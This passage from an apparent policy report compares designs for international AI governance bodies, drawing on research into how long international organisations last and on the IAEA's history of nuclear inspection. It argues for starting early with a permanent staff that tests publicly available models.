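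Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a variant later that year in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. The proposed organisation would certify countries, not companies, by checking whether each government enforced agreed standards at home. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. This would give reluctant governments a commercial reason to join, which most other designs lack.

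**A shared laboratory like CERN.** *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023), proposes a single international laboratory and a ban on building the most advanced AI anywhere else. It argues that this is urgent because the race between companies rewards whoever takes the fewest precautions. CERN, the European physics centre near Geneva, was set up quickly, about four years after UNESCO called for regional laboratories in 1950. But CERN asked governments to pay for physicists, and none had to close a laboratory to join.

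**A scientific panel like the IPCC.** The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments. In October 2023 a group that included Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an equivalent on AI safety, arguing that politicians could not regulate what they did not understand. The UN's panel on AI is close to that idea. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, two years after its founding, so this is the easiest of the designs to build quickly. The IPCC has lasted 38 years without the power to order any country to cut its emissions.

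### How long international organisations last

International organisations are less durable than their reputation suggests. In *Death of International Organizations* (2020), the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni examined more than 500 organisations that governments had created since 1815 and found that more than a third no longer existed. Her article *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021) finds that outside shocks, such as wars, were a leading immediate cause. The organisations most likely to succumb were new, had few members or lacked a central structure. The network of AI institutes is two years old and has ten members and almost no central structure.

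In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (2021), Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra tested which design features were associated with survival among 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014. Only secretariat size made a statistically significant difference, and organisations with large staffs coped better with outside pressure. Treaty clauses meant to help organisations adapt to change had no detectable effect on survival.

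As with Lewis's US agencies, the causation may run the other way, because governments pay for large staffs at organisations they already value. But staff probably do help an organisation last, because they can look for new work when the old work ends, find allies among the members and warn of threats early. An AI institute that consisted only of a yearly meeting would have nobody to do this.

Survival is also a low standard. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) found that about 52% of the international economic organisations it studied were alive and working, 10% were dead, and 38% were "zombies", which kept operating but made little progress on their mandates. Zombies therefore made up about 42% of the survivors (38 ÷ 90). Most of these organisations deal with regional trade, so a body that tests AI models might do better or worse.

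Gray links an organisation's vitality to whether it can attract capable staff and whether governments leave them free to work. Good people are easier to hire in a city where they want to live. For an AI institute, pay is a harder problem than location, because its best candidates could earn far more at the companies they would be testing, and UN salary scales don't adjust for that.

### The atomic energy precedent

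Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The agency was originally meant to work like a bank. Countries with uranium and other nuclear material would deposit some of it, and the agency would lend it for power, medicine and farming. A small group of mostly Western countries drafted the statute, then brought in the Soviet Union, India and others, and 81 countries approved the final text.

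| Step | Date | Years after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Countries approve the statute | October 1956 | 2.9 |
| The agency opens | July 1957 | 3.6 |
| First agreement that allows inspection | 1959 | about 5 |
| First general rules for inspections, small reactors only | January 1961 | 7 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty makes inspection compulsory for members without nuclear weapons | March 1970 | 16 |
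| Standard agreement covers all of a country's nuclear material | 1971 | 17 |
| Additional Protocol widens access to undeclared activities | May 1997 | 43 |

The founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote strong inspection powers into its statute but limited when they applied. Inspectors were to have access "at all times to all places and data" only in projects that the agency supported or where a country had asked for inspection. For years there was little to inspect. The agency was also meant to act as a bank for nuclear material, but this role never became important, because the United States and the Soviet Union preferred to supply their friends directly. Its first supply deal was a small sale of Canadian uranium to Japan.

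Two things turned the agency into a real inspectorate. The United States began handing over to it the checks that American officials had been making on exported reactors and fuel. Then the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered countries without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours were not secretly building bombs, if they gave up the right to build their own and accepted inspections.

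The inspections had a serious weakness. Inspectors checked the material a country had declared, and Iraq, which had accepted full inspections, ran a secret weapons programme partly at the same site they were visiting. Its scale became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency's governing board then reaffirmed that inspectors could ask to see undeclared places, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. More than 130 countries have since brought it into force.

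The agency does well on the tests of existence and use. It has outlived the Soviet Union, and governments that dislike its findings still argue about them. Its record on obedience is mixed. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and left the agency in 1994, and Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025 after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Alliances, cost and fear of retaliation explain some of that restraint, and nobody can say how much is due to the inspectors.

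### Why AI would be harder to inspect

The Non-Proliferation Treaty left the five countries that already had nuclear weapons almost free of inspection. They accept only voluntary arrangements and choose which sites to offer. Binding inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, which receive benefits in exchange. If an AI agency copied this bargain, Kenya and Japan would submit to inspection while the United States and China kept control of their own developers, leaving nearly all AI developers outside the agency's oversight.

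Inspectors also need something to measure. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and its inspectors try to show that no such quantity has gone missing. AI testers have no comparable unit of danger, and a model can be copied without anything going missing. Computing power may be the best substitute, because large data centres are easy to find and their chips can be counted, but developers keep learning to do more with less of it.

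The potential gains for members differ less. Poorer countries want computing power, trained staff and access to good models, much as they wanted reactors in the 1950s. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, and WAICO promises training and technology. So far these offers come without conditions. The IAEA's early aid programmes became useful to its inspectors because countries that accepted the aid also had to accept inspection. An AI body that hands out computing power could set the same condition from the start. Richer countries would need a different reward, such as early warning of security flaws found elsewhere.

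### Weak and early, or strong and late?

Guterres told the Security Council that AI is changing societies faster than their institutions can adapt, and Economic Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, argued that cooperation on governing AI cannot wait. But a quick agreement must be one that the least willing members will sign.

Waiting for strong terms worked poorly in the nuclear case. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work and punish cheating, and no country could veto the penalty. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto or to accept controls while the United States kept its weapons. The plan failed within a few years. By the time Eisenhower made a much weaker proposal, three countries had tested nuclear weapons.

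The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows a middle course. It has strong terms, including on-site inspections, but it takes effect only if 44 named countries ratify it. Several, including the United States and China, have not, so after 30 years the inspections still cannot begin. The members set up a provisional organisation anyway. It runs more than 300 monitoring stations worldwide, and these detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

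The stations work without North Korea's permission because an explosion sends waves through the ground and the air. Similarly, testers can examine an AI model that the public can use without its developer's permission. An institute could start testing such models at once, publish the results and build up a skilled staff without waiting for a treaty. To test models that companies keep for internal use, it would need the developer's consent or a law requiring access.

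A weak body can also do harm. GoBifo villages sent fewer funding proposals to other donors, and a weak institute could similarly let governments feel that they had dealt with the problem. The IAEA's history suggests that strengthening an AI body later could take too long. Each large increase in the IAEA's powers followed years of negotiation or an alarming discovery, and the Additional Protocol came 40 years after the agency opened, while AI developers release new models every few months.

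On balance, the evidence favours starting early with a permanent staff and work that needs nobody's consent, such as testing public models. Governments could negotiate binding powers separately, as countries did with the nuclear test ban, so that a refusal by the US or China would delay inspections but not the institute's other work.
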